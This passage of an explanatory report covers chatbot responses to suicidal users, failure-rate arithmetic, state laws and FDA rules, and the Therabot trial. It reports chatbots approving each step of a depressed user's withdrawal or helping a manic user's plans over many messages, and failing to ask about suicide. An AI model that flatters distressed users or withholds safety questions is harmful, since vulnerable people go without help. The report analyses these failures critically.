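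This can help where a hotline number can't, because a user who will not call anyone may still answer the door to a friend. But the user has to set it up beforehand, and someone who has told nobody about their thoughts may be the least likely to do so. Users also have to be able to find it, and Chatterjee had trouble doing so in September 2026, as she reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*. Parents who link their account to a teenager's are supposed to get similar alerts, but a report in October found that these had failed to reach parents, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

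In August 2025, OpenAI said it might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people but was not reporting self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it could be reasonable to alert the authorities when a minor expresses suicidal intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

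### Small failure rates and a billion users

If OpenAI's 2025 estimate still held, 1.5 million of every billion weekly ChatGPT users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Nobody outside the company knows how often ChatGPT fails them. Assume, purely for illustration, that it gives 1% of them a seriously harmful or inadequate reply:

1,500,000 × 0.01 = 15,000 people a week

At an assumed failure rate of 0.1%, the number would still be 1,500 people a week. The 8% or 9% of replies that failed OpenAI's tests can't be used in this formula, because OpenAI made those conversations unusually difficult. Most of the 15,000 would come to no harm, since many of them have other sources of help. But a failure rate that would be excellent for one therapist can leave many people without help when a single system talks to so many people.

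The same arithmetic limits human review. About 8,900 people an hour would need review if the weekly total is 1.5 million. If we also assume that each case takes five minutes, nearly 750 reviewers would have to be on duty at all times. OpenAI describes its team as small. If only 1% of those users had a trusted contact, eight reviewers at a time would be enough. Human review can therefore work for an optional feature with few users, but for nearly everyone else, ChatGPT's reply has to be good enough on its own.

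### What state laws require

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT plausibly falls under the law because many people use it as a companion, though it isn't mainly marketed as one.

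An operator may not let such a chatbot talk with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details online. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that it isn't human.

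From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued, and they must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. People who suffer an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

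Illinois instead restricted AI therapy in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, under conditions, for tasks such as keeping records. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect clients' emotions. They must also review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

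The act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, but exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. A company that advertises an "AI therapist" in Illinois is clearly taking a legal risk, but it is uncertain whether the act covers a general chatbot that comforts a user without claiming to treat anything.

Courts may define some of these duties. By February 2026, a California court had coordinated several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

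### Which duties anyone can check

| Duty | What an inspector could check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Refer users who express suicidal thoughts (California, New York) | Whether a referral appears in test conversations | Whether the chatbot asks about danger that users only hint at |
| Publish the crisis protocol (California) | Whether it is online | Whether the chatbot still follows it after 40 messages |
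| Report the number of referrals (California) | The count | How many users needed one, and how many called |
| Remind minors to take a break (California) | Whether the reminder appears every three hours | What the chatbot wrote in between |
| Leave therapy to licensed professionals (Illinois) | What a company advertises and who conducts the sessions | How well a general chatbot supports distressed users |

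A crisis referral is the easiest of these to test, because an official with a list of test messages could find failures in an afternoon. Published results suggest that inspection is worthwhile. In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (2026), a roundup of published tests on an app maker's website, Moen reports that none of 29 mental-health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis. A consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts.

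A chatbot could satisfy the referral duty by posting a hotline number at the first mention of suicide and then ending the conversation, although clinicians warn that withdrawing may make the user feel abandoned. On VERA-MH, the models' most frequent serious failure was not asking directly about suicide. Neither state's referral duty expressly requires a chatbot to ask, but California's requirement for evidence-based measurement might, if regulators read it to mean that a chatbot should ask the questions a clinician would.

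The annual count of referrals will be difficult to interpret. Suppose one company reports 200,000 referrals and another, with the same number of users, reports 50,000. The first may have more users at risk, a more sensitive detector, or a chatbot that repeats the hotline in every message. It would help if companies also reported how many users received a referral and how many followed the link. It would also help to run the same set of simulated patients through both apps.

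The rules in the table fit slow harms worst. None would stop a chatbot from approving each step of a depressed user's withdrawal, as in the loops that Weilnhammer and colleagues describe, or from helping a user in a manic episode plan a business over hundreds of messages. A law could require companies to test long conversations and publish the results, but setting a passing score would be much harder because clinicians agree poorly about quality. Regulators could more easily require evidence on specific events, such as the turn at which a chatbot first asks about safety. The tests should use the app as well as the API.

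Illinois avoids the measurement problem by regulating who provides therapy instead of how good it is. This protects people from products that claim to do more than they can. But it would also exclude an AI therapist that outperformed human therapists, and it might still allow a poor general chatbot that doesn't claim to provide therapy.

### The Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates products according to their intended use. Software intended to diagnose or treat a disorder is generally a medical device, and its maker may have to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. Under guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA largely does not regulate low-risk products that only promote general wellness, such as by helping users relax. Two apps that run on the same model and give the same replies could therefore face very different requirements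 if one claims to treat depression and the other to reduce stress.

In November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental-health devices that use generative AI. The agency had not yet authorised any. It asked the committee to consider an imaginary therapy chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression, and then riskier versions, such as one available without a prescription or one for children. The committee, whose advice doesn't bind the agency, also discussed how such devices should detect suicidal thoughts.

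The FDA asks for evidence on whether patients get better, which benchmarks don't provide. But its approach covers few of the conversations people are having now. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a treatment for depression, and a user treating it as a therapist doesn't by itself make it a medical device.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first randomised trials of a generative AI chatbot built for therapy. The Dartmouth College researchers assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks or to wait. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting group. The difference persisted four weeks later.

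That is a substantial benefit, and no benchmark score could have established it. However, people on a waiting list get no attention and know they are missing out, so the trial can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from the effect of having something to talk to. A comparison with an ordinary chatbot would be more informative. The trial of university students in *JAMA Network Open* included face-to-face therapy, but that therapy seemed to do little for anxiety.

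The Therabot results don't apply to ChatGPT either. The researchers built Therabot for treatment and excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis from the trial. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a user seemed to be at risk or the chatbot replied inappropriately. A student using a general chatbot has no such supervision and may have symptoms that would have excluded them from the trial.

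Trials of this size also provide little evidence about rare harms. Even if none of the 106 people assigned to Therabot had come to serious harm, the true rate could still have been as high as about 3 ÷ 106, or 2.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that a harm affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 users, a trial would need about 30,000 people using the chatbot with no cases.
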